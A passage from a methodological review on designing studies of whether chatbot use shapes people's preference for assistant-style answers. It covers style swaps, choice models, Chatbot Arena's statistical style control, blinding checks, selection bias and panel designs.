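Rater studies also use far fewer pairs, because human judgements are expensive. Reber and colleagues rewrote 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60, while Bharadwaj and colleagues paid their participants $1 per judgement. Accidental changes average out over thousands of rewrites, but a few bad pairs can shift the result of a study with only 100.

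Both versions have passed through a model, so even the plain one may sound like a chatbot. Miletić and Falk found that paragraphs polished by GPT-3.5 had longer words and a less varied vocabulary than the originals. If the plain versions keep traces like these, the two styles will differ less than the researcher intended, and the style effect will probably look too small. Researchers can check by having people write the plain versions for some questions and seeing whether the effect grows.

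Bharadwaj and colleagues tested RATE-style pairs with people. They covered five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), with 100 pairs for each and three judgements per pair, and took the majority choice. Reward models disagreed with the human majority in roughly 15% of the pairs that tested lists, the lowest rate of the five, but in more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. Researchers therefore can't save money by replacing human raters with a model.

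The study also suggests that swaps exaggerate some effects. In a sample of the reward models' training data, human raters compared ordinary answers that differed in many ways at once. When only one answer had list formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time. The association between list structure and people's choices was substantially stronger in the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when little else differs. A swap may therefore measure a style's influence when raters are paying attention to it, which could be greater than its influence in everyday use.

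For four of the five features, the participants were paid workers who had passed a recruitment platform's test for AI tasks. Most had presumably read plenty of text in the style of AI assistants, so these results are not a baseline for people who have never used chatbots.

### Weighing style against content

Raters usually judge answers that differ in both style and content. A simple model of their choices gives each a weight:

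log-odds of choosing A = b_content × (content difference) + b_style × (style difference)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing, so they are zero when the chances are equal. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in scores split into content and style. The content difference is 1 if A has the better content, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. The style difference is 1 if only A is in assistant style, −1 if only B is and 0 if both have the same style.

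Suppose raters choose the assistant-style version 62% of the time when the content is equal. Then b_style is ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. If they choose the answer with better content 70% of the time when the style is equal, b_content is ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. When a plain answer has better content than an assistant-style one, the log-odds of raters choosing the plain answer are 0.85 − 0.49 = 0.36, so they should choose it about 59% of the time.

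| First answer against second answer | Log-odds | Share choosing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant style against plain, equal content | 0.49 | 62% (measured) |
| Better against worse content, same style | 0.85 | 70% (measured) |
| Better content in assistant style against worse content in plain style | 1.34 | 79% (predicted) |
| Better content in plain style against worse content in assistant style | 0.36 | 59% (predicted) |

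A crossed design can test the two predictions. For each question, the researcher writes a better and a worse answer, each in both styles, making four versions. The worse rice answer might leave out the instruction to cool the rice within an hour. Different raters then see different pairs, including some where the better answer is in the plainer style. *RM-Bench* uses a similar design to test reward models, with a better and a worse answer to each question in all three forms.

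The predictions will fail if style matters more for some content than for other content. For example, raters might choose assistant style 56% of the time when both answers are good but 68% of the time when both are weak, because neat formatting hides the weakness. The average is still 62%, but if the better plain answer beats the worse plain one 70% of the time, it should beat the worse assistant-style answer only about 52% of the time, instead of the predicted 59%. With 400 independent choices, the margin of error around 59% is about five percentage points, which is just small enough to distinguish the two rates. In practice the study needs more choices, because those made by the same rater or about the same question tend to be alike.

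The two weights also depend on the material. In this example, assistant style counts a little over half as much as the flaw in the worse answer (0.49 against 0.85). With a more serious flaw, such as advice to leave the rice out overnight, b_content would presumably be larger and style would look less important, even though the raters' taste hadn't changed. A study that compares style with content should therefore describe the flaw.

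### Why raters shouldn't supply the content scores

An early experiment by Hosking and colleagues shows the problem with using raters' accuracy scores as the model's measure of content. Besides the instruction to answer cautiously, they gave chatbots hidden instructions to sound authoritative, use simple words or use technical language. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers, a second marked errors and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers sounded. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

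The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in all kinds of answers, but they missed more in the assertive ones. If a study used such scores to measure content, the content measure would already include part of the influence of style, and b_style would be too small. The estimate of typicality bias from HelpSteer has the same weakness, because it used raters' own correctness scores to hold correctness equal.

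A separate test in the same study found that one kind of error in an answer can affect how raters judge its other qualities. The researchers sometimes showed a question with an answer to a different question. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the mismatch doesn't make an answer's claims false.

The experiment dates from 2023, and its models are now far out of date. It also changed more than style, since each instruction produced a new answer with its own facts and errors. The researchers' own checks only partly made up for this, because they knew the hypothesis and described their labels as not strictly unbiased. But the lesson for a rater study doesn't depend on the particular models. Content scores should come from people who check each claim against a reference, preferably from a list that removes the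 original style.

### Statistical style control

The public voting site Chatbot Arena has too many votes and too varied a set of questions for anyone to rewrite every answer. Its operators adjust for style statistically, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. Their equation resembles the choice model above, but uses one overall strength for each chatbot in place of a content score for each answer:

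log-odds of A winning = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (style weight × style difference)

For each feature, the style difference is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, then put on a common scale. An answer of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts as very different from one of 20, while 520 and 500 count as nearly the same. Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headings at 0.024 and bold type at 0.019. A one-unit advantage in length on this scale would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 56%.

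The adjustment lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Unlike a swap, this method doesn't assign the style. A chatbot may write at length on questions it can answer well and briefly on those it can't, and a single strength figure can't capture that variation in quality, so some of the weight on length may reflect better content. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

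Such estimates depend on which features the analysis includes. The weight on lists was 0.111 when the analysis included only formatting, but fell to 0.031 once length was included, since answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Adding another feature could change the weights again. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that added the number of emojis and a five-level measure of sentiment. LMArena acknowledges that this analysis is still observational and that better answers may also tend to have more positive wording.

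Style control has the advantage of using questions that people wanted to ask and unedited chatbot answers. Researchers can use each method to check the other. If swaps on a sample of Arena questions showed a much smaller effect of length than the votes do, differences in content would be a likely explanation. Style control removes all of the estimated influence of style from the ranking, even where a list makes an answer easier to use.

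### What labels and reputations do to ratings

Hiding the source matters because people judge the same text differently when they think they know who wrote it. Haverals and Martin (2026) tested this in *The Human-Authorship Halo* using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They paired English translations of 30 versions with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. Each of 556 people saw five pairs and chose the passage in each that better matched the named style.

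Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. With correct labels, they chose it 47.8% of the time, and with the labels reversed, 61.5%. Reversing the labels alone raised GPT-4's share by 13.7 percentage points. Some of this may reflect Queneau's fame, because the human label included his name. Haverals and Martin got similar results with neutral labels, but only when language models did the judging.

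A shift of this size could hide most of a real style effect. If raters choose assistant style 62% of the time when they aren't thinking about its source, and suspicion of AI lowers that by 7.5 points, the study would record only 54.5%. The 7.5 points is the difference between Haverals and Martin's unlabelled and correctly labelled conditions.

Reputation can have a similar effect. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six models to generate an image, write an outreach message and invent funny acronyms. Before they began, each saw a page that described the model as better than it was, worse than it was, or accurately. Those who read the inflated description rated the model's expected intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who read the deflated one.

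The gap between these groups narrowed with use but didn't fully close. The quality of people's work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on the model's real capability, not its description. People's impressions changed depending on whether the model had met their expectations, and these changes had no detectable relation to the quality of their work. The effect of the descriptions didn't vary detectably with how often people used chatbots, although a study of this size could miss a modest difference.

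Morabito and colleagues conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards may measure raters' expectations at least as much as the models themselves. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because participants rated a named model after working with it, whereas leaderboard voters choose between anonymous answers. Visitors to *compar:IA*, the French government's comparison site, learn which models wrote the answers only after giving feedback (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). A model's reputation could influence their votes only if they recognised its writing.

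Regular visitors might learn to do that, since the site reveals the names each time. A rater study should withhold the names until each rater has made all her choices, and its instructions should not reveal the purpose of the comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues told participants that the responses came from AI models and asked them to pay close attention to "the content and formatting". This is a reasonable way to get careful judgements, but in a study of habit it would draw raters' attention to the feature being tested. Haverals and Martin, by contrast, kept every mention of AI out of the task for participants in the unlabelled condition.

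### Testing whether the blinding held

Researchers can hide an answer's source but not its style, because raters are comparing styles. Many people will take a greeting and a bulleted list as signs of a chatbot, and some heavy users recognise AI text very well. The end-of-session questions should therefore test two things separately.

One check is whether raters can tell which original answers came from people and which from chatbots. If blinding has held, they should be right about half the time, because the study uses equal numbers of each and puts both into both styles. A much higher figure would mean that the wording or content reveals the source. Another check is which version of each pair raters believe a chatbot wrote. They might name the assistant-style version in 80% of pairs while identifying the answer's true origin no better than chance. Raters would then be blind to the true source,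 but their beliefs about it would still follow style closely enough to affect their choices.

To test whether beliefs about the source affect the style effect, researchers can tell a random half of the raters, truthfully, whether a person or a chatbot wrote each original answer, and tell the others nothing. If the style effect is about the same in both groups, these beliefs probably have little influence on it. This is better than dropping the raters who suspected a chatbot, because the style itself caused their suspicion, and dropping them would leave the raters who had noticed the style least.

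Miletić and Falk's pilot study shows why raters' stated attitudes can't replace this test. Twenty researchers in natural language processing compared 200 unlabelled pairs of paragraphs, each with a human original from a research paper and GPT-3.5's polished version. Two raters judged each pair. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 2 is the maximum in either direction, raters favoured the polished version by 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement and 0.12 for authenticity. The 0.08 difference for trustworthiness was too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

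In later interviews, five of the participants were generally negative about AI writing. Most said they had made assumptions about which paragraph was the AI's, based on signs such as repetitive vocabulary, punctuation and the number of references, but they weren't very sure. Someone who relied on the interviews would have expected the group to prefer the human originals.

The contrast doesn't prove that anyone unknowingly chose what they claimed to dislike, because the ratings come from all 20 participants and the attitudes from only five. The researchers also didn't formally count how often participants identified the AI's paragraph, so a participant may have disliked AI writing in general and still thought a particular polished paragraph was clearer. If every rater guessed which paragraph in each pair was the AI's, and described her attitude toward AI writing at the end, researchers could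 compare attitudes, guesses and choices within the same person.

The pairs also limit what the pilot can show about style. Miletić and Falk picked them from those whose two versions differed most, so raters' preferences may be stronger than they would be for typical polishing. Many of the prompts asked GPT-3.5 to improve the text, for instance its coherence or readability, so raters may have chosen the polished paragraphs because they were clearer.

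Even a perfectly blinded comparison with identical facts measures only how much style matters to a rater, not where her taste came from or whether the style helps her. To find out whether chatbots influenced her taste, researchers have to give the same pairs to people with different amounts of exposure to chatbots.

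## Comparing raters new to chatbots with heavy users

In the simplest study of this kind, researchers give the same blinded pairs to two groups of raters. Heavy users are raters whose chatbot use exceeds a threshold set in advance, such as daily use for six months. Chatbot-naive raters have used chatbots little or not at all, though they may have read AI-written text without knowing it. If heavy users choose the assistant-style version in 62% of pairs and naive raters choose it in 52%, the style effect differs between the groups by 10 percentage points.

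Comparing the groups' average ratings would answer a different question, because heavy users may simply score everything more generously. Suppose raters score the two rice answers separately, from 1 to 5:

| Raters | Assistant-style version | Plain version | Average | Difference between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Chatbot-naive raters | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.2 |

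Heavy users' scores are 0.6 points higher, but both groups favour assistant style by the same 0.2. A regression can estimate the two differences separately:

score = a + b_style × S + b_heavy × H + b_both × (S × H)

Here S is 1 for the assistant-style version and 0 for the plain one, and H is 1 for heavy users and 0 for naive raters. The coefficient b_heavy measures how much more generously heavy users rate in general, 0.6 in this example. The coefficient b_both measures any extra weight they give to assistant style, zero here. Statisticians call b_both an interaction, and a study must estimate it to show whether the groups differ in their taste for the style.

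Adding raters improves the comparison more than adding pairs. With 100 raters in each group and 20 pairs per rater, the margin of error around the gap between groups is about four percentage points, if raters' rates typically differ from their group's average by ten points. Doubling the number of raters cuts the margin to about three points, while doubling the pairs per rater cuts it only to about three and a half.

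### Measuring exposure

Asking people only how often they use chatbots doesn't show how long they have used them or for what. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and asked separately about frequency, length of experience and five kinds of use. Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, 55.5% had started more than a year earlier, but about 17% had started within the past six months. Nearly two-thirds used them very often for practical tasks such as writing text or looking up facts, and 31% used them at least occasionally for personal support. Two people who both answer "weekly" may therefore have read very different amounts and kinds of chatbot prose.

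Heavy users may also have seen different styles from one another. About three-quarters of weekly users said they didn't change the tone settings, so most presumably read the product's default style. But a heavy user who has told her assistant to answer in plain paragraphs may see few bulleted lists. So may one who mainly talks to a chatbot aloud, though only 1% of weekly users relied mainly on voice replies.

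A study should record at least the amount, recency, product and task:

- **Amount** is best counted in answers or words read. If liking grows with the logarithm of exposure, as in Zajonc's experiments, the levels should be multiples of each other, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 answers.
- **Recency** matters because a taste may fade. A rater who used a chatbot daily until last spring shouldn't count as a current daily user.
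- **Product** matters because assistants differ in their default style, and the same product can change when its developer updates the model.
- **Task** affects what the rater reads. A programmer may receive hundreds of answers a week that consist mostly of code.

Usage logs measure some of a rater's past chatbot use more accurately than she can recall it. With her consent, researchers can count the answers in her exported chat history and measure their length and the share that contain lists. But the log doesn't show what she actually read, and it usually omits her work account and any other chatbots she uses. Questionnaires can cover those gaps, although words such as "often" mean different things to different people. A practical compromise is to give every rater the questionnaire and collect logs from a subsample to check how reliable the questionnaire responses are.

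Putting raters in the wrong group makes a real gap look smaller. If a fifth of the people in each group belong in the other, true rates of 62% and 52% become 60% and 54%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.

### Where to find chatbot-naive raters

People who have never used a chatbot are scarce on online research platforms. Enock and Margetts recruited through one such platform, Prolific, and 92.7% of their respondents had used one. Of these users, 7.7% had done so only once or twice. If they count as naive along with those who had never used one, about 14% of the whole sample would qualify. To find 100 naive raters in a similar sample, a study would have to screen about 700 people, or almost 1,400 if it required no use at all.

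The wider population contains more people new to chatbots than online rater pools do. Enock and Margetts matched their sample to the UK population by age, gender and region, but they warn that people who join Prolific are probably more digitally engaged than the public. They cite a 2026 survey by Ipsos for the BBC in which 58% of the UK public had used a chatbot and 35% did so weekly. Researchers can try to reach non-users through libraries, community groups or the post. Non-users may soon be harder to find, since a different survey put the share of users at 40% in 2025.

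People who still avoid chatbots in 2026 are unlikely to be typical raters. They may be older, have jobs that involve less writing, or object to AI on principle. Recruiting in countries where fewer people use chatbots would make it easier to find raters new to them, but it would add differences in language and schooling.

Raters new to chatbots have also read AI text. Enock and Margetts point out that people who never seek out a chatbot still see AI-generated summaries in search engines. AI phrasing can also reach readers through text published under a person's name. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted the phrase "rather than" in research papers on natural language processing. It appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. Two recent OpenAI models used it even more often when the team had them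 write papers from real titles and abstracts. The counts can't show how much of any particular 2026 paper a chatbot wrote, but people who read such papers now see the phrase far more often, whether or not they use a chatbot.

Comparing heavy users with naive raters estimates what direct use adds to the background reading of chatbot text that both groups share. If that reading has already made naive raters fonder of assistant style, the gap between the groups will understate the total influence of chatbots. Preference data from before ChatGPT, such as the 2020 choices between summaries, provide a baseline from less exposed raters, but researchers can't ask those raters to judge new pairs.

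### What existing studies have found

Three recent studies relate people's chatbot use to their judgements of AI responses, tools or writing. None varied style while holding content equal, and none reported the interaction between style and exposure.

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 161 people in advice-giving jobs, such as teachers and counsellors, to judge replies to posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Each post had four replies: two from forum members, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5. Raters saw the replies in random order and weren't told their sources. They rated the chatbots' replies higher, and their previous use of chatbots had little effect on the scores. Of the six qualities tested, only clarity showed a difference by previous use (coefficient 0.13, standard error 0.06). This borderline result could easily be due to chance, because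 there were six tests and no correction for their number.

Exposure could still change taste despite this result. The analysis included prior use as a separate term, like b_heavy, so its coefficient measures how much higher more experienced users scored the four replies on average. It could be zero even if these users scored the chatbots' replies higher and the human ones correspondingly lower. An interaction between use and source would have tested for that, but it would not have separated style from content, because the chatbots and the forum members gave different advice. Most of the raters already used chatbots, so the study also had few people with low exposure.

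In *Beyond Average Gains*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students on a programming course to learn about graph algorithms with either an ordinary text chatbot or a version that added fixed stages and animated diagrams. Both versions ran on GPT-3.5, and the analysis covered 282 students. On a five-point scale, students who rarely used chatbots rated the ordinary version about 1.5 points lower than daily users did for "user adoption" and about 1.4 points lower for "learning management". The team reported no significant difference by frequency of use for the visual version.

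The students knew they were using an AI tool, and the two versions differed in interface, not response style. Rare users may have struggled with the ordinary chatbot because they had to work out what to ask next, which is more a matter of skill than taste. Selection is also plausible. People who find chatbots pleasant are presumably more likely to keep using them, and students who had felt comfortable with chatbots in the past rated the ordinary chatbot higher on several measures than those who had felt neutral. A significant difference in one condition and no significant difference in the other doesn't establish that the conditions differ. Li and colleagues present these subgroup results as exploratory.

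In a third study, *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) had 233 students at a Chinese university score the logic of two passages on the same topic, one by a student and one by Baidu's chatbot. They also asked the students directly for their opinions of AI writing, including its style, on a six-point scale. The 151 frequent users had higher opinions of its efficiency (3.58 against 3.27) and logic (3.69 against 3.49) than the 82 occasional users did, but the two groups' opinions of its style were almost identical (2.89 and 2.86).

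This is only weak evidence that frequent use changes people's views of what AI can do but not of how it writes. The comparison by frequency concerned general opinions, and a person who calls AI writing formulaic may still choose the bulleted answer. All the students had used AI, so the comparison leaves out people who never have. Cun and colleagues hid the source of the passages, but blinding probably failed, because about 90% of 129 students in a companion experiment with the same kind of material correctly picked out the AI's passage. The two passages also differed in their arguments and evidence, not just their style.

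### How selection can produce the same gap

Suppose a study with properly matched pairs finds that heavy users choose assistant style 62% of the time and naive raters 52%. Exposure could have caused the gap, but so could selection, meaning that the groups already differed in a way that influenced who became a heavy user.

Imagine that everyone's taste is fixed. Some people like structured text and choose the assistant-style version 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 48% of the time. People who like structure may take to chatbots more readily because chatbots give them the layout they enjoy. If they make up 64% of heavy users but only 18% of naive raters, the groups' choices are:

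heavy users: 0.64 × 70% + 0.36 × 48% = 62%

naive raters: 0.18 × 70% + 0.82 × 48% = 52%

The whole 10-point gap appears even though chatbots have changed nobody's taste. Adding pairs or raters would only make the estimate of the gap more precise. Selection can also hide a real effect of exposure. If people who prefer plain prose were more likely to become heavy users, perhaps because they write for a living, exposure could raise their liking for assistant style until it matched that of new users.

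The economist James Heckman analysed this problem in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), with unemployment as one of his main examples. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later. Being out of work may itself raise their risk, for instance because they lose skills. Heckman called this state dependence. Or they may always have been at greater risk, which is heterogeneity.

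He illustrated the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball stands for a spell of unemployment. Under heterogeneity, each person has an urn with a fixed mix, and some urns contain more red balls than others. Under state dependence, everyone starts with the same mix, but drawing a red ball changes the mix in that person's urn. Either way, people who have drawn red before are more likely to draw it again. A habituated taste for bullet points is a form of state dependence, since each bulleted answer makes the rater a little more inclined to choose the next one. In the example above, heterogeneity produces the entire gap.

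### Separating habit from earlier taste

Matching is the easiest partial remedy. Researchers pair each heavy user with a rater new to chatbots of similar age, education and occupation, and compare choices within the pairs. This helps only if they also match on the taste that led people to chatbots, which is difficult to measure afterwards. Writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may provide evidence of that taste. For example, someone whose emails from 2021 are full of headings and lists probably liked structure already.

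Matching raters on an imperfect measure of preference can leave most of the selection effect in place. Suppose a questionnaire correctly identifies 80% of the people who like structured text and 80% of those who don't. Among people it labels as liking structure, heavy users in the example would still choose assistant style about 9 percentage points more often than naive raters. Among the rest, the difference would be about 6 points. With groups of equal size, matching on the questionnaire would remove only about 3 points of the 10-point gap, even though the whole gap comes from selection.

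Researchers should also avoid matching raters on anything that chatbot use may have changed. Enock and Margetts found that people who used chatbots at least weekly scored nearly 19 points higher than others on a 100-point scale of optimism about chatbots, after adjusting for age, gender, education and politics. Their optimism may have led them to use chatbots, but it may also have come from using them. Matching on current optimism could therefore remove part of the effect of exposure along with the selection bias.

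Comparing the groups on structured text unrelated to chatbots can help reveal selection. For example, raters could choose between a printed timetable and a paragraph with the same train times. If heavy users prefer the timetable more strongly than raters new to chatbots do, the groups probably differed in their liking for structure before any exposure to chatbots. The check isn't conclusive, because a taste learned from chatbots could spread to other text.

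#### Quasi-random access

Sometimes people get access to a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with their tastes. Suppose a company introduces an assistant one office at a time, in the order in which technicians happen to upgrade the buildings. After some months, 70% of staff in the early offices are heavy users, compared with 20% in the offices still waiting. Staff in the early offices choose assistant style in 57% of pairs, and those in the waiting offices in 54%. If the offices were otherwise alike, the effect of becoming a heavy user is:

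(57% − 54%) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 6 percentage points

The calculation compares everyone in the early offices with everyone in the waiting ones, whether or not they use the assistant. Comparing users with non-users within an office would reintroduce selection bias. Dividing by 0.50 adjusts for access having turned only half of the staff into heavy users, and the result applies to that half.

This estimate depends on two assumptions. The order of the offices must be unrelated to taste, which would be false if managers started with the most enthusiastic teams. Access must also affect choices only by making people heavy users. If the assistant came with a training course that recommended bulleted summaries, the course might account for some of the three points.

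#### Learning from people who move

Economists have used migration to study how habit affects shopping. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2012), Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow examined purchases by about 38,000 American households in 238 categories of packaged goods. The leading brand in a category often differs from state to state. Local prices, advertising and availability could explain this, or people could have become used to the brand they grew up with. Someone who moves to another state immediately faces different prices and a different selection, but she still has her past experience with brands in her old state.

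On average, about 60% of the difference in brand shares between the old state and the new one disappeared as soon as people moved. The remaining 40% shrank slowly, taking more than 20 years to halve. The immediate change reflects local conditions. The slow change suggests that purchases keep building a preference over many years, since a taste fixed for life would not drift. Few people move to get a particular brand, so selection is a smaller worry here than in a comparison of people who chose different brands in the same town.

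A rater study could use people who change employers. Suppose some employees move from a firm whose assistant answers in plain paragraphs to one whose assistant uses bulleted lists. Blinded pairs make both styles equally available, so nothing comparable to a change in prices would shift their choices immediately after the move. If exposure forms the taste, recent arrivals should choose like their former colleagues, and those who have been there longer should choose more like their new colleagues. If taste is fixed, time at the new firm should make no difference.

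The comparison with shopping has limits. Chatbots have been in wide use for less than four years, so the study couldn't detect a change as slow as the one in brand preferences. Many employees also use another chatbot at home, which weakens the contrast between firms. Employees who dislike the new firm's way of writing may leave sooner, so those who remain would seem to have come to like it. Randomly assigning exposure avoids the selection that these methods can only reduce, but it usually allows only a short period.

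### When heavy users recognise AI text

Even if the groups had identical tastes before exposure, using chatbots may have taught heavy users to recognize AI text, which would make blinding less effective for them than for naive raters.

The clearest evidence of such skill comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired people to judge whether articles were written by a person or an AI. On the first 60 articles, five people who often used chatbots for writing detected 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. Four others, who used chatbots only for other tasks or not at all, flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Across 300 articles, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong once, even though some of the AI articles had been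 reworded or written to avoid detection.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found no detectable link between how often people used AI and how well they recognized human writing, whether or not they received feedback. The researchers showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages and asked which one a person had written. Participants who learned the right answer after each pair were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who got no feedback.

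The studies differed in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | Russell and colleagues | Milička and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nine hired freelancers | 254 people, mostly from a university laboratory's volunteer pool |
| Exposure | Use of chatbots for writing tasks | Frequency of AI use of any kind |
| Text | English articles of up to 1,000 words | Czech passages of about 100 words |
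| Instruction to the AI | Write an article from a title and subtitle | Continue a human text in the same style |
| Feedback | None | After each pair for one group |

Readers had much less to recognise in the Czech passages, because they were short, the AI was imitating a particular writer, and the researchers had removed the formatting. Experience with AI text in English may also help little in Czech. How exposure is measured probably matters too, because someone who asks a chatbot for facts every day may pay less attention to its phrasing than someone who edits its drafts for a living.

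Russell and colleagues' result is also weaker as evidence about frequent users in general. They found one frequent user with near-perfect accuracy, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. This shows that such people can be found, but not that heavy use usually produces the skill. A professional editor may have noticed phrasing before ever using a chatbot, so selection could again explain the result. The skill also has limits, since one of the five detected 93.3% of reworded GPT-4o articles but only 16.7% of articles by a newer model, o1-Pro, whose informal language the rater mistook for a person's.

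The two findings are therefore compatible. Some heavy users recognise AI text when it is long and has a typical chatbot style, but frequency of use is a poor predictor of who can recognise a short passage written to blend in. Style swaps are closer to the first case because one version of each pair is written to include the features that make chatbot text recognisable.

#### How recognition distorts the comparison

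Suppose exposure has no effect on taste, and both groups would choose assistant style 55% of the time if they never thought about its source. Suppose also that recognising the style as a chatbot's makes a rater 10 points less likely to choose it, and that 80% of heavy users but only 20% of naive raters recognise it. Heavy users would then choose it 47% of the time and naive raters 53%. Researchers might conclude from this six-point gap that heavy users had grown tired of the style, although exposure had changed their beliefs about its source rather than their taste for it.

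Recognition could just as easily shift the gap in the other direction, since a heavy user who trusts chatbots may choose the assistant-style answer because she recognises it. Cun and colleagues found that students' scores for the two passages were related to their opinion of AI's logic, and frequent users held the more favourable opinion. In Kumar and colleagues' study, raters marked the chatbots' replies as AI-generated far more often than the human ones, yet still preferred the chatbots' replies.

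Raters can also come to dislike a feature they recognize when it starts to seem like a sign of careless writing. Zamaraeva and colleagues offer suggestive evidence from the phrase "rather than". Two of the researchers, who also use chatbots in their own writing, labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase from research papers without seeing which year each came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, yet each found at least one annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers.

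Familiarity is only one possible explanation. The annoying uses also tended to be less favourable to the rejected alternative, so some may just have been worse writing. The two annotators had expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more. There was also no comparison group of people who didn't use chatbots.

The same study found that raters in preference datasets tend to favour responses containing the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that a rater comparing two single responses gives credit for the contrast and doesn't see it often enough to tire of it, whereas someone reading a whole paper might. If they are right, ordinary pairwise comparisons could miss a dislike that heavy users feel in daily use. Researchers could test this by having some raters read ten answers in the same style before choosing, and others only one.

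Researchers can also give heavy users fewer clues about the source of a response. Russell and colleagues' frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. The source should therefore be harder to identify in pairs that share the same plain wording and differ only in layout than in pairs that also add stock phrases. If heavy users still like assistant style more than new users do in the layout-only pairs, recognition is a less likely cause. If the gap appears only when the stock phrases are present, researchers need to find out what raters believed about the source before treating it as a difference in taste.

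## Following the same raters over time with unchanged responses

Few raters change employers at a time that suits a study, but nearly everyone's chatbot use changes over a year or two. Researchers can use this change by running a panel, which tests the same people repeatedly and compares each rater with herself. Someone who liked lists before she ever used a chatbot will choose them at both the first test and the fifth, so a fixed taste can't explain a change between the two. This removes selection on fixed tastes, which could by itself produce the whole gap between heavy users and newcomers.

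The responses have to stay the same too. If researchers put the rice question to a chatbot again every spring, they would get a new answer each time, and a rater's verdict might change only because the answer did. A panel therefore needs frozen items, which are responses or pairs of responses that researchers keep unchanged, including their layout on the screen, so that raters can judge them again later.

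### Setting up the panel

1. Recruit people before they use chatbots regularly, or as soon afterwards as possible.
2. Build blinded pairs that differ only in style, store them and never edit them.
3. Test the raters every few months, mixing the frozen pairs with new ones so that the repeats don't stand out.
4. For each pair, ask which version the rater would rather have received, with no option of a tie. Then ask of each version whether it would have been good enough.
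5. Between tests, log how much each rater uses chatbots, which ones and for what.

Raters who have never used a language model are getting harder to recruit. In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) went back to 530 people who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset in late 2023. Over that period, the share who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. A panel that starts now will mostly recruit people with some exposure, so it can estimate only the effect of further use. If liking grows with the logarithm of exposure, that effect may be small even when the total effect is large.

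The two questions in step 4 separate relative verdicts, which compare two answers, from absolute verdicts, which judge one answer by the rater's own standard. The table shows how a hypothetical panel's verdicts might change over six months if its standards rose or its taste for assistant style grew.

| | First test | Later, if standards rise | Later, if the taste grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the assistant-style version | 55% | 55% | 62% |
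| Find the assistant-style version good enough | 80% | 70% | 82% |
| Find the plain version good enough | 78% | 68% | 72% |

Choices may also shift for reasons that have nothing to do with a rater's own chatbot use, such as news coverage that makes everyone warier of AI. The analysis should therefore compare raters whose use rose with raters whose use stayed about the same over the same months. Suppose the first group's rate of choosing assistant style goes from 54% to 61%, and the second group's from 53% to 56%. The estimated effect of the extra use is:

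(61% − 54%) − (56% − 53%) = 4 percentage points

Following the same raters over time reduces bias, but it doesn't reduce the number of raters needed. If raters' true rates typically change by ten points more or less than their group's average, a panel with 100 raters in each group and 20 pairs per test would have a margin of error of about five points, which is too wide to detect the effect. This margin is slightly wider than that of a single comparison between heavy users and newcomers, because each rater's change combines the noise of two tests.

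The calculation also assumes that the two groups would have changed equally if their chatbot use had stayed the same. Someone who starts a job full of slide presentations may come to like bullet points because of the slides, and use a chatbot more because of the job. Researchers would then wrongly attribute the new preference to the chatbot.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The largest body of repeated judgements comes from Chatbot Arena, whose visitors formed an unplanned panel. They could vote for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and they learned the models' names only after voting. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They are the same team that compared people's stated priorities with their ratings in PRISM.

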